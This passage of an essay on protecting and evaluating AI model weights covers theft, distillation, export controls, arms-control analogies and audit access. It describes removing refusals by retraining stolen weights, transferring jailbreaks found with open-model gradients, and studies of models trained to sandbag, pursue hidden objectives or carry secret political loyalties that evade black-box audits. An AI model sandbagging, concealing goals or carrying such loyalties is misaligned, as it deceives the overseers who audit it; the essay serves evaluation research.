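| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Sealed buildings, government-style vetting, perhaps living quarters on site |

Apart from the rule about laptops, the examples come from the 2026 benchmarks for insights. The first two levels are mostly good practice, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many leading developers may already have reached them. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a company works, and some of their measures might require government help. The experts they consulted disagreed about whether the most expensive physical protections, such as shielding rooms against stray radio signals, were worth it. Those with a background in intelligence mostly thought so, while some from ordinary cybersecurity did not.

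Weights are easier to protect at the top security levels than insights are, because few people need to read the weights. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Sella Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 report, says most work in the laboratories doesn't require direct access to the full weights, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. Rules that protect insights have to cover nearly everyone who does research. A developer could reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

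### What someone could do with a copy

To run a stolen model, a thief needs code, chips and some skill as well as the weight file. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. The weights alone would fill 11 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, so two eight-chip servers would be enough. Rounding every weight to half a byte makes the model somewhat less accurate but cuts the file to 500 gigabytes, which fits on three of these chips.

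That is expensive for a hobbyist, but a company, a criminal group or a state could afford it, and could rent the machines. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The only prerequisites it named for abusing stolen weights were computing power to run them and the architecture, which a thief might be able to infer from the file.

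The developer's safeguards would not be much of an obstacle to a thief. Some are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. These run on the developer's servers, so a thief can run the model without them. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further on examples in which it complies. This takes far less computing power than the original training, because the model already has the knowledge and only its tendency to refuse has to change. Hobbyists routinely do this with openly released models and share the results.

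How dangerous the copy is depends on what the model can do and what its user still lacks. A model that is good at breaking into computers can act through the same network it runs on. If a model explains how to grow a virus, its user still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill. Weights are therefore a hazard in roughly the way a very good, tireless adviser would be, and may supply most of what the user lacks in one case and very little in another.

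### A theft that leaves the stock intact

Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits. A connection of 10 gigabits a second would move the file in about 27 minutes. The half-byte version would take less than seven.

By contrast, a thief who steals highly enriched uranium leaves the store short by the amount taken, so anyone who weighs the contents properly can discover the theft, even years later. IAEA inspectors aim to notice within a month the loss of about 25 kg of uranium-235, which would come with a few kilograms of other uranium. A thief with that amount has enough for about one bomb and would have to steal again to make another. If the police recover the metal, they can weigh it and know how much is still missing.

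None of this works for the weight file, because a thief takes a copy and the original stays on the developer's server. The thief can then make a thousand more copies and run them all at once. If the police recover a stolen drive, they can't tell from it how many other copies exist. RAND reported in 2024 that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had already leaked irreversibly.

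A developer can still try to catch the copying while it happens. It would take 500 million written answers of 4 kilobytes each to equal the 2-terabyte file, so a sudden transfer of that size should stand out in the records of outgoing traffic. The developer can also limit the speed at which data leaves the servers that hold the weights. At 10 megabits a second, copying the file would take 18 and a half days instead of 27 minutes. RAND regarded the size of the files as an advantage for the defender for this reason, and AI Frontiers likewise specifies "unthrottled" access when it calls copying trivial. But an intruder might erase the record of a transfer, and an insider might avoid leaving one by walking out with a drive.

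The table compares weights with the nuclear and biological objects that inspectors have had to deal with.

| | Can someone copy it? | Can an inspector count it? | Can someone use it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium | No; more has to come from mines and enrichment plants | Yes, by weighing and measuring, with some error | No; a bomb also needs a design and skilled manufacture |
| Centrifuges | Only by building more | Yes, where the host declares them | No; they need uranium, power and connecting pipes |
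| Warheads | Only by building more, with new nuclear material | Yes, though it is hard to prove that each one is genuine | Nearly; they need delivery and sometimes a code to arm them |
| Microbes | Yes, by growing them, with occasional mutations | Not usefully, since the number keeps changing | Partly; growing and using them takes equipment and know-how |
| Weights | Yes, exactly and within minutes | No; software can identify a file but can't count its copies | Nearly; they need chips, code and some skill |

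Of the items in the table, microbes are the most similar to weights, though they multiply more slowly and are harder to use. Warheads match weights only in the last column, and an inspector cannot smuggle out a perfect copy of one.

### What the evaluator is asking about

Suppose a model could explain how to grow a dangerous virus, but the developer's website blocks such explanations. An evaluator might test the weights, to learn whether the model would give the explanation once someone had removed the safeguards. This matters most if someone might steal the weights. The evaluator might instead test the deployed system, to learn whether a customer can get the explanation through the website. That system consists of the weights, the developer's standing instructions to the model, the filters, the tools the model can use and any checks on customers. Or the evaluator might examine the developer's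 conduct, such as whether it tested for this ability before the launch and acted on the results.

The answers can differ. Here the weights are dangerous, but the website may be safe, and the developer may or may not have behaved well. A filter can make the deployed system less dangerous than its weights, while "scaffolding", programs that let a model use tools, break up a task or check its own work, can make it more capable. Developers often add scaffolding, so someone who tests only the bare weights may miss abilities that customers already have.

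Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, find the same distinction in American law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if a student works it out from public sources. Zhang and Henderson argue that if the public can retrieve such information from openly released weights, the weights themselves might be legally secret. If the developer keeps the weights and can filter the answers, perhaps only the answers are secret. This reading is untested, and the case they rely on, about a 1979 magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, isn't binding. They also suggest that only the weights that hold the nuclear information might be secret. Those weights would be hard to separate from the rest, because information in a model is usually spread over many weights that also have other functions.

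Model weights are a secret, a hazard and an object of evaluation all at once when the developer has kept them to itself, the model would be dangerous without its safeguards, and the evaluator wants to know about that danger. Leading models can easily meet all three conditions. If the question is instead about the developer's conduct, an evaluator might answer it from test records, messages and interviews. The developer may still object, because these can contain many research insights, but it would not have to hand over a dangerous file.

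### Four awkward cases

When a developer releases a model's weights to the public, the weights are no longer secret, though the training methods may still be. RAND says there is then no longer any value in securing particular copies. Evaluators can download the weights and examine them however they like, which removes the inspection problem. But any hazard remains, and the developer can no longer contain it by recalling the weights.

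Open release also limits how long other developers can keep a capability scarce by keeping their weights secret. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in July 2026 the US government's AI evaluators judged GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. The gap could be larger in the most dangerous skills. But if the comparison is roughly right, guarding a leading model's weights may delay the spread of its abilities by only months.

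In August 2026 Tech Brew reported that a new White House framework for testing models before release covered only closed ones. It suggested that one reason might be that anyone can strip the safeguards from open weights, which would make a safety review ineffective. That is true of a review that tests the safeguards, but a review of what the weights can do without them would be more useful for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer can't recall open weights after release.

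A model can also be valuable and harmless. An online shop's recommendation system might contain years of customers' buying habits, which a competitor would want, but it can do little except rank products. US chip export rules reflect a similar judgement. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), they exempt computing power used exclusively for commercial recommendation systems, as long as the company files a report. For such a model, a confidentiality agreement backed by the threat of damages may be enough protection, as it is for many trade secrets. A program that can only rank products is fairly obviously harmless, but an evaluator has to find out whether a general language model is harmless, and the finding could become outdated when someone discovers a better way to use or retrain the same weights. RAND allowed for this by suggesting that developers might protect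 potentially risky models by default until someone has assessed them.

Without the key, an encrypted weight file is indistinguishable from random numbers, so the holder can't run it, an evaluator can't examine it, and a competitor learns little beyond its size. The key makes the file a secret, a hazard and an object of evaluation again. A typical key is 32 bytes, small enough to fit in a text message, so a limit on outgoing traffic won't stop someone from sending it out. A thief might also keep the encrypted file for years and wait for somebody to leak the key. Encryption in storage also doesn't protect the weights while they are in use, because whoever runs the model has to decrypt them.

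In the last case, distillation, an imitator copies some of a model's abilities without stealing the file. The imitator sends the model many prompts, saves the answers, and trains a second model to produce similar ones. The second model (the "student") gradually acquires some of the abilities of the first (the "teacher"). At RAND's 2024 estimate, generating a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost less than $5,000, compared with tens of millions to train a teacher like GPT-4. The imitator also has to pay for the student's training, but can start from an open model that already writes fluently.

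AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI has suggested DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's o1 model to build R1. The article describes distillation as partly reconstructing the teacher's weights, which is misleading. A distiller doesn't need the teacher's weights. The student has its own weights and perhaps a different architecture, so comparing the two files would show no match. Extracting a model's actual weights is also possible to some extent, and the same article says researchers have recovered whole chunks of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries.

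By the definitions above, the teacher's weights are still secret after distillation, though less valuable. The student may be a hazard if the dangerous abilities carried over, and it may lack the teacher's refusals if the imitator left those out of the training examples. RAND's 2024 report considered the risk of mimicry as well as theft and copying. A developer that guards only the weights file can lose much of the file's value by serving customers as usual.

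### Weights in American export law

For nearly two years, US export regulations had a separate category for some model weights. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which was mainly about advanced chips. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the category, numbered 4E091, covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). Exporting them to any country would require a licence, which BIS would normally refuse except for a short list of allied destinations. BIS said it knew of no model that yet met the criteria.

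Published weights were exempt from the licence requirement. Unpublished weights were also exempt if a published model had used more operations in training. If the largest open model had taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer need a licence. This has some logic, since controlling the export of one model achieves little if anyone can download a stronger one. But the number of operations measures the effort that went into training, and only indirectly what the model can do. A small model trained specifically on dangerous biology could fall far below the threshold.

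On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and would formalise this later. It told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime, but the text stayed in the regulations. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release announcing the rescission was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

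Commerce also found other ways to restrict models. In January 2026 it began to consider exports of certain Nvidia chips to China case by case, on conditions that included a promise by cloud companies not to transfer weights trained on the chips. National Law Review reports that on 12 June it sent the developer Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring licences before any foreign person could access its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A second letter exempted some trusted partners, and access to Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. The letters restricted remote use of the models, even though no weight file would have crossed a border.

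BIS removed category 4E091 in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms the removal and gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for public comments. The rule focuses on chips and who may use them remotely. The June letters reportedly relied on other powers, including controls on uses by foreign military intelligence, so Commerce could probably restrict a particular model in the same way again.

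## The argument that inspecting weights means giving them away

A developer that wants to keep outside evaluators away from its weights could argue like this:

1. Nuclear inspection protects secrets because inspectors measure something other than the design.
2. Weights have no separate measurable property that shows how dangerous they are.
3. To judge the danger, an evaluator therefore needs access to the weights.
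4. Anyone with access to the weights can copy them.
5. A copy both loses the secret and spreads the hazard.

Inspection would then cause the harm that inspectors are there to prevent.

The conclusion doesn't depend on premise 1, which only explains why the IAEA can usually avoid the problem. If physicists succeed in checking warheads without learning their design, they will have shown that premise 1 is too broad, but the developer can still argue from the other four premises.

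The argument's weak point is the word "access", which must mean the same thing in premises 3 and 4 for the argument to be valid. An auditor may have access to a bank vault in the sense that she can count the gold while a guard watches, without being able to take it home. If "access" means having a copy, premise 4 is trivially true, but premise 3 becomes the claim that nobody can judge a model without taking a copy away, which needs evidence. If it means being able to examine the model on the developer's machines, premise 3 is easier to believe, but premise 4 becomes the claim that nobody can do this without also being able to copy the file, which needs evidence too.

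Someone who is able to copy the weights may also never do so. Suppose that 50 employees can already copy them, and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 4.9 per cent. Adding five equally trustworthy evaluators raises it to about 5.4 per cent. Whether that increase is acceptable depends on what the evaluators might find.

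### Running, seeing, modifying and holding

Black-box access lets someone run a model by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, as customers do. They could still use the outputs to train another model to imitate it (distillation), but the developer can limit this by capping the number of outputs.

Seeing the weights means reading the numbers themselves, or the intermediate results that the model computes from them. A person reading a trillion weights at one a second would need nearly 32,000 years, so an evaluator would use software. Software that can read every weight can also copy every weight to another drive, unless something limits what it can send out. If the evaluator's program could read a 2-terabyte file of weights but return only a 1-megabyte report each day, getting the whole file out would take about 5,500 years. But a single report could still contain a description of the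 model's architecture, or the key to an encrypted copy that someone has already stolen.

Modifying means changing the weights, usually by further training. An evaluator might train away a model's refusals to find out what a thief could get it to do. Seeing the weights and modifying them both count as white-box access, whether or not the evaluator may take a copy. The training can happen on the developer's machines, but it produces a second, more dangerous set of weights, which someone then has to delete.

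Holding the weights means having a copy that can be run, read and retrained without the developer's involvement. It is the only kind of access that the developer can't withdraw, because the holder may have made more copies.

Premise 4 is therefore true by definition if an inspector holds the weights. If the inspector only runs, sees or modifies them, whether the premise is true depends on how well the developer's machines prevent the weights file from leaving.

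### When enough transparency is too much

States had a similar problem long before AI. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, asked why states so often refuse to let inspectors in. Arming is expensive (states spent about 2.2 per cent of the world's output on their militaries in 2016), and rivals could save money by agreeing on limits. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but a state can dispel that fear by accepting inspections.

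Their answer is that inspectors also learn other things, which could help the other side in a war or an arms race. In their mathematical model, one state could arm and another monitors it, and any deal between them has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that the monitoring state must be likely enough to catch cheating that cheating isn't worthwhile. The security requirement is that inspections must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to break the deal and exploit what it has learned. Transparency therefore sets a minimum level of openness, and security sets a maximum. The minimum rises if the monitored state could arm quickly or would gain a lot of power by arming. The maximum falls if inspectors come across many other secrets.

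A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a deal can become impossible. Country B has promised country A not to build a certain weapon. B gains 30 if it cheats undetected and loses 20 if A catches it. Once the chance of detection reaches 60 per cent, B no longer gains on average from cheating, because 0.4 × 30 equals 0.6 × 20. The deal is worth 12 to A, so A will keep to it as long as it would gain no more than 12 from exploiting B's secrets.

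| Chance that A catches cheating | B's average gain from cheating | Value to A of secrets learned, if few are nearby | Value to A of secrets learned, if many are nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 3 | 6 |
| 40% | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| 60% | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| 80% | −10 | 12 | 24 |
| 100% | −20 | 15 | 30 |

If B keeps few secrets near the inspected sites, any level of inspection from 60 to 80 per cent suits both countries. If B then moves other military work into the same buildings, every visit reveals twice as much. A would now break the deal at any level above 40 per cent, and B would still cheat at any level below 60, so no level works even though neither country has become more hostile.

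With weights, the value of the secrets revealed might jump instead of rising steadily as evaluators get more access. Suppose an evaluator who tests a model remotely has a 50 per cent chance of finding a forbidden ability and learns secrets worth 4, while one who holds a copy has a 90 per cent chance and learns secrets worth 100. Under the thresholds from the example, remote testing isn't reliable enough and holding a copy reveals too much. But if an evaluator could work on the developer's machines, with a 65 per cent chance of finding the ability and secrets worth 10 revealed, the two sides could agree. The developer is in effect arguing that no such middle option exists.

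Coe and Vaynman also show that if monitoring revealed nothing else of military value, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. They tested the theory on three historical settings, including Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both concealed weapons work and guarded him. He had reason to worry, since the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he had weapons to hide. An AI developer might likewise refuse an evaluator for reasons unrelated to a dangerous model.

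In Iraq, the secrets about Saddam's protection were "colocated" with the places where weapons might have been. An ingenious inspector might have found a way to search for the weapons without learning how Saddam was protected. This is harder with model weights, because the same file is both secret and dangerous.

As one remedy, Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that gets the access it needs and reports only whether the host is complying. Both sides would have to trust it, and it would have to keep out the monitoring state's spies. If it holds a copy of the weights, thieves also have another place to steal them from, and could use them against people in countries outside the deal. The two-state model leaves out this kind of harm.

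### Technologies that are hard to tell apart

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) sorted 24 weapon technologies by two properties. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. When this is hard, inspectors have to look more closely. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If it is widely used, inspectors who come to check one thing will also learn about many others.

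| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals with restricted inspections, or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: deals with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since about 1970: almost no deals |

They place five technologies in the bottom right corner, which they call the "dead zone". Of these, only biotechnology has an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it has no inspections.

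Their account of nuclear inspection competes with premise 1. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so inspectors have to get close. Vaynman and Volpe think states tolerated this because nuclear technology has so few other uses that an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but mentioned no security risk beyond the civil nuclear programme. If this explanation is right, separating material from design was only part of what made nuclear inspection acceptable. A method that let evaluators examine weights without learning how the model works might still be unacceptable to a state whose army and intelligence services use the same model.

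Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. They argue that military and civilian systems will look alike from outside, and that telling them apart will require access to their inner workings, which states will refuse. They suggest that states agree on behaviour instead and watch for its effects, though they acknowledge that a state could then respond only after the damage was done.

Their prediction about AI has less support than their historical account. The dataset excludes technologies that merely enable or improve weapons, and they describe AI as an enabling technology. They also focus on whether a system is military or civilian, while an evaluator may want to know whether a model could help someone make a virus, which is a concern whoever uses it. A technology can also change category. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for satellites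 and missiles. By the early 1970s its missiles were in silos, its space rockets had become larger, and American intelligence could easily tell them apart.

### Preparation, signals and filters

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, by Baker (2023), is more hopeful. Baker reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreement and concluded that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable challenges of verifying AI treaties would be no greater than those states had already managed. States have accepted a lot of exposure before; the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The strongest system for each kind of agreement has had no known major failures, and each grew out of a weaker one. Baker therefore recommends building an incomplete system early, so that states can strengthen it quickly when they want to. Researchers would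 also have to develop secure and affordable ways of checking AI chips without exposing the user's data.

A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue that inspecting weights means giving them away. Under Baker's proposal, inspectors would use the chips to check compliance with rules on training, so it could succeed without anyone examining a weight file. The nuclear record is also less reassuring than it seems, because it includes at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and an earlier IAEA system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities.

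Premise 2 gets its most direct support from Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and write mainly about military systems. They point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. One treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, and inspectors could tell them apart by the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no analogous method for detecting harmful outcomes before they happen. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a model do, can't yet provide evidence that AI experts would generally accept as conclusive. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* summarises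 this as AI having "no comparable signal to read", which goes further than the paper does.

The comparison is a little unfair to AI, however. The neutron detector could identify a type of missile but couldn't predict whether anybody would launch it. Fujimoto and Benz want to predict what a model will do in a crisis, which is much harder. For a narrower question, such as whether a model can find a certain kind of software flaw, evaluators can agree on a test and a pass mark. A pass would be good evidence of the ability, although a fail might only mean that the evaluators hadn't found the right way to prompt the model. Fujimoto and Benz also suggest measuring the computing power that goes into military AI, though they say researchers still have to establish how well it tracks the danger.

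In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think that states can't verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after a few years of serious effort. One of their schemes includes a data centre that both sides have checked, where programs could process secret information without revealing it. If evaluators could test weights there without being able to remove them, premise 4 would be false for that kind of access.

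Daley doubts that better technology will settle the matter, because it can also extract more secrets. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs and let a joint body check records of chip use. Over time, these records might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images and data on electricity use and hiring, they might also reveal when its next model is due. A rival could also store the records and analyse them years later with better AI.

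He expects this to produce a feedback loop. The host fears what a rival could infer, so it hands over less. The rival is then less sure that the host is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more access, which makes the host more afraid.

Daley proposes slowing the loop through "filterability". The monitoring system should keep the answer about compliance separate from everything else it picks up, and the host should be able to verify what the system collected, kept and disclosed. Testers would look for leaks after repeated queries and after combining the results with other data. This is more demanding than the IAEA's promise of confidentiality, because the host doesn't have to take the inspector's word. But Daley says it is conjecture that monitoring of advanced AI chips could achieve this against a hostile state.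 He cites recent work that reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, and says it doesn't settle the question.

Daley's loop can also run in the other direction. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of missile facilities, then concluded that it couldn't accept them at home. According to Coe and Vaynman, American negotiators later narrowed the plan to one production facility, with a sensor to detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. The smaller request and better sensor reduced the exposure, and both governments came to see the risk as mild. They signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987. Daley doesn't estimate how strongly each step in his loop drives the next, so it is hard to say when something similar could happen with AI. The missile sensor also had to detect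 only one banned type, and a filter for weights would need an equally specific thing to detect.

### What would refute the premises

Premise 1 is a claim about history. It isn't true of all nuclear inspection if inspectors have ever measured a secret design directly, reached a credible answer and learned nothing else. It would also be weaker if historians found that hosts cared less about separating material from design than about how little else inspectors could see, as Vaynman and Volpe suggest.

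To refute premise 2, researchers would have to find a measurement that reliably predicts danger and doesn't require examining the weights. It would have to work on new models, including ones whose developers tried to fool it. The parties would also need to agree beforehand how much error they could tolerate, since even weighing uranium involves some.

Researchers could test premise 3 by planting hidden abilities in some models and having three teams examine the same set, one with black-box access, one with white-box access on the developer's machines, and one with copies to take away. If the black-box team found as much as the others, evaluators wouldn't need to see the weights to find hidden abilities. They wouldn't need their own copies if the team using the developer's machines did as well as the team with copies. The answer might differ from one danger to another.

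Premise 4 is an engineering claim that developers could test by hiring skilled attackers to pose as evaluators and try to get the file out. One success would show that the arrangement tested was unsafe. Failures would be weaker evidence, because even if 30 independent attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence).

Premise 5 is partly a matter of definition, since a developer loses exclusive control once an outsider has a copy. How much harm follows is an empirical question. A copy in a government vault as secure as the developer's own servers might add little risk. If anyone can already download a model with the same dangerous abilities, one more copy also adds little risk, though the developer may still lose money.

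The conclusion also contains a judgement about how much risk is worth taking. In early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Each government had chosen its number according to how much uncertainty it could accept. Daley points out that neither number came from seismology. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that would have needed inspections.

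## What an evaluator can learn with and without access to the weights

Many people who want outside evaluation accept the developer's third premise, that judging a model's danger requires access to the weights, and conclude that developers should provide it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) made this case when, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models could do little more than send prompts and read the answers.

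Casper and colleagues object to testing without the weights mainly because nobody can try every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. If an evaluator tries 3,000 prompts and sees no failure, the failure rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 0.1 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). But a service that answers 10 million such prompts a day could still fail up to 10,000 times a day, and a failure that depends on one unusual phrase might never come up in the sample. Casper and colleagues add that an evaluator who sees only the final answer can't study the model separately from its filters, and that a model's explanation of its answer often doesn't match how it reached that answer.

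"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" describes "de facto white-box" access, under which an auditor can run any analysis that full white-box access allows but can't copy the weights. The paper doesn't argue that evaluators need a copy, so its argument for access to the weights is only an argument for letting evaluators examine the model on the developer's machines.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access and treats it as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box results reflect how the system behaves in practice, the same method works on any model, and the developer exposes less. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more access. Several experiments have since compared what auditors find with different kinds of access.

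### What each kind of access permits

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What this can add |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Set tasks, try to get round refusals, count failures | Proof that the model can do something |
| Reasoning traces | Read the working that the model writes before its answer | Signs that it refused or held back |
| Token probabilities | See how likely each possible next token was | Evidence of rare answers, from fewer tests |
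| Further training through an interface | Supply examples on which the developer's machines retrain the model | Abilities hidden by refusals or underperformance |
| Internal activity | Read or alter intermediate results while the model runs | Patterns that never appear in the text |
| Documents, code, data and staff | Compare the model with how the developer made it | The origin of a fault |

Token probabilities let an evaluator measure rare answers without slow, repeated sampling. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a dangerous question once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator would need about 30,000 tries to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one "yes". If the interface returns probabilities, a single query shows that the probability of "yes" is 0.01 per cent. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues list this among the benefits of "grey-box" access, which lies between black-box and white-box, in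 *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). They also warn that an evaluator could use the same probabilities to work out the model's size and parts of its architecture.

With access to internal activity, an evaluator can also calculate gradients, which show how a tiny change in each number would affect the answer. A program can use them to search for prompts that make the model misbehave. Evaluators without this access can sometimes use prompts found by running such a search on another model. Casper and colleagues report that people found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using an open model's weights, then tried them on the closed models.

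### Lower and upper bounds on what a model can do

To show that a model can do something dangerous, an evaluator only has to get the model to do it once, under conditions that rule out luck or outside help. If the model breaks into a realistic test network under those conditions, access to the weights adds nothing to the finding. An evaluator therefore doesn't need the weights to establish a lower bound on a model's capability.

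An upper bound on a model's capabilities is much harder to establish, because a failed test may only mean that the model refused or that the evaluator prompted it badly. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), evaluators have to test a version without safety guardrails to establish one. Developers often have a "helpful-only" version, which they haven't trained to refuse, and an evaluator can test it through an ordinary interface. Reasoning traces also help, because they may show that the model chose not to answer.

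A model might also underperform without refusing, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested whether evaluators could detect this. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to do worse than they could on certain tests. The other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to mislead the evaluators. A second team had to identify the underperforming models, at first using prompts, transcripts and readings of internal activity. After 160 person-hours, it had identified one of the two, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

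The evaluators relied too much on transcripts and prompting, and the models' odd habits often looked suspicious. Readings of the models' internal activity were more useful and correctly pointed to one underperforming model, but also gave false alarms. In a second phase, the evaluators had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on correct answers. They classified two of the five models correctly.

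Two out of five is still worse than guessing, but the training worked better than that score suggests. Training on a single correct example of a task was enough to restore full performance in every underperforming model. Training sometimes improved the harmless models as well, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. That matters to an evaluator who wants to accuse a model of hiding its ability. It matters much less to one who only wants to know what the model can do, because they can use the model's score after training, whatever the reason for the improvement.

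This kind of training needs no copy of the weights, but the method has had only a limited test, in a study that used ten models, counting a practice round, and one team of evaluators. Taylor and colleagues also caution that models trained to underperform on cue may be easier to restore than a model that underperforms deliberately without having been trained to. An upper bound also depends on how hard the evaluator tried. A thief who trains the model on better examples might get better performance from it, so a careful evaluator would leave a margin between the highest score measured and the level considered dangerous.

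### Looking for a hidden goal

A model could also be capable and cooperative in every test, yet in some situations pursue an aim its users don't know about. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained such a model and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Its hidden aim was to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers. Three teams found the aim, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth had only an interface to the model.

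This result doesn't show that the successful teams succeeded because they had the weights, although it is often cited in favour of white-box access. Those teams could also read the training data, which is where the odd behaviour came from. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to give some teams only the data and others only the weights.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) comes close to the first of these. In it, Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme actions that favoured a particular politician, but only if the user already held certain extreme views. The models did this in about 70 per cent of new conversations that met the condition, and at most once in 40 when the condition was absent. Auditors then questioned the models using five black-box techniques, collecting 30 answers for each combination of technique, model and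 level of prior knowledge. They found the behaviour in none of the answers unless they knew which politician to ask about, even when they knew what triggered it. With the politician's name, the best technique found it in 17 per cent of answers from one of the models, but the rate for most combinations was still zero or close to it.

Checking the data worked better. Lamerton and Roger asked a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate how worrying 100 random training conversations were. When 12.5 per cent of the data came from the harmful set, so did five of the seven conversations with the highest rating. At 3.1 per cent, only one of the three conversations with the highest rating came from the harmful set, though that is enough to start an investigation.

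This shows that training data can reveal a behaviour that prompts miss, without anyone examining the weights. Rarer contamination would be harder to find. If only 0.1 per cent of the conversations were harmful, a random sample of 100 would include no harmful ones about nine times out of ten, so the auditor would have to search far more of the data. A clever attacker might also use training examples that look harmless individually. Lamerton and Roger didn't try white-box methods, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the weights would also have revealed the behaviour. Other researchers have detected hidden triggers in some earlier models with simple readings of internal activity, but nobody knows whether this would work on models trained to defeat it.

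*AuditBench* itself provides the best evidence on the effect of internal access without the data. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, making up references or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Most were then trained not to admit the behaviour when questioned. The auditor, a program built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and in most runs had one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

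The program succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with chat alone and 58 per cent with the best tool. In that tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text, without the usual chat format. Two similar tools reached 53 and 52 per cent. None of the three requires access to internal activity, but all require an interface that lets the evaluator control the raw text, which an ordinary chat website doesn't offer.

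White-box tools helped with auditing some models and hindered it with others. In the models that were easiest to audit, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. In models with stronger training against admissions, they lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points. The worst tool was a form of steering that added a pattern to the model's internal activity as it ran, with the aim of making it more honest. Success fell to 22.3 per cent because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on these false admissions.

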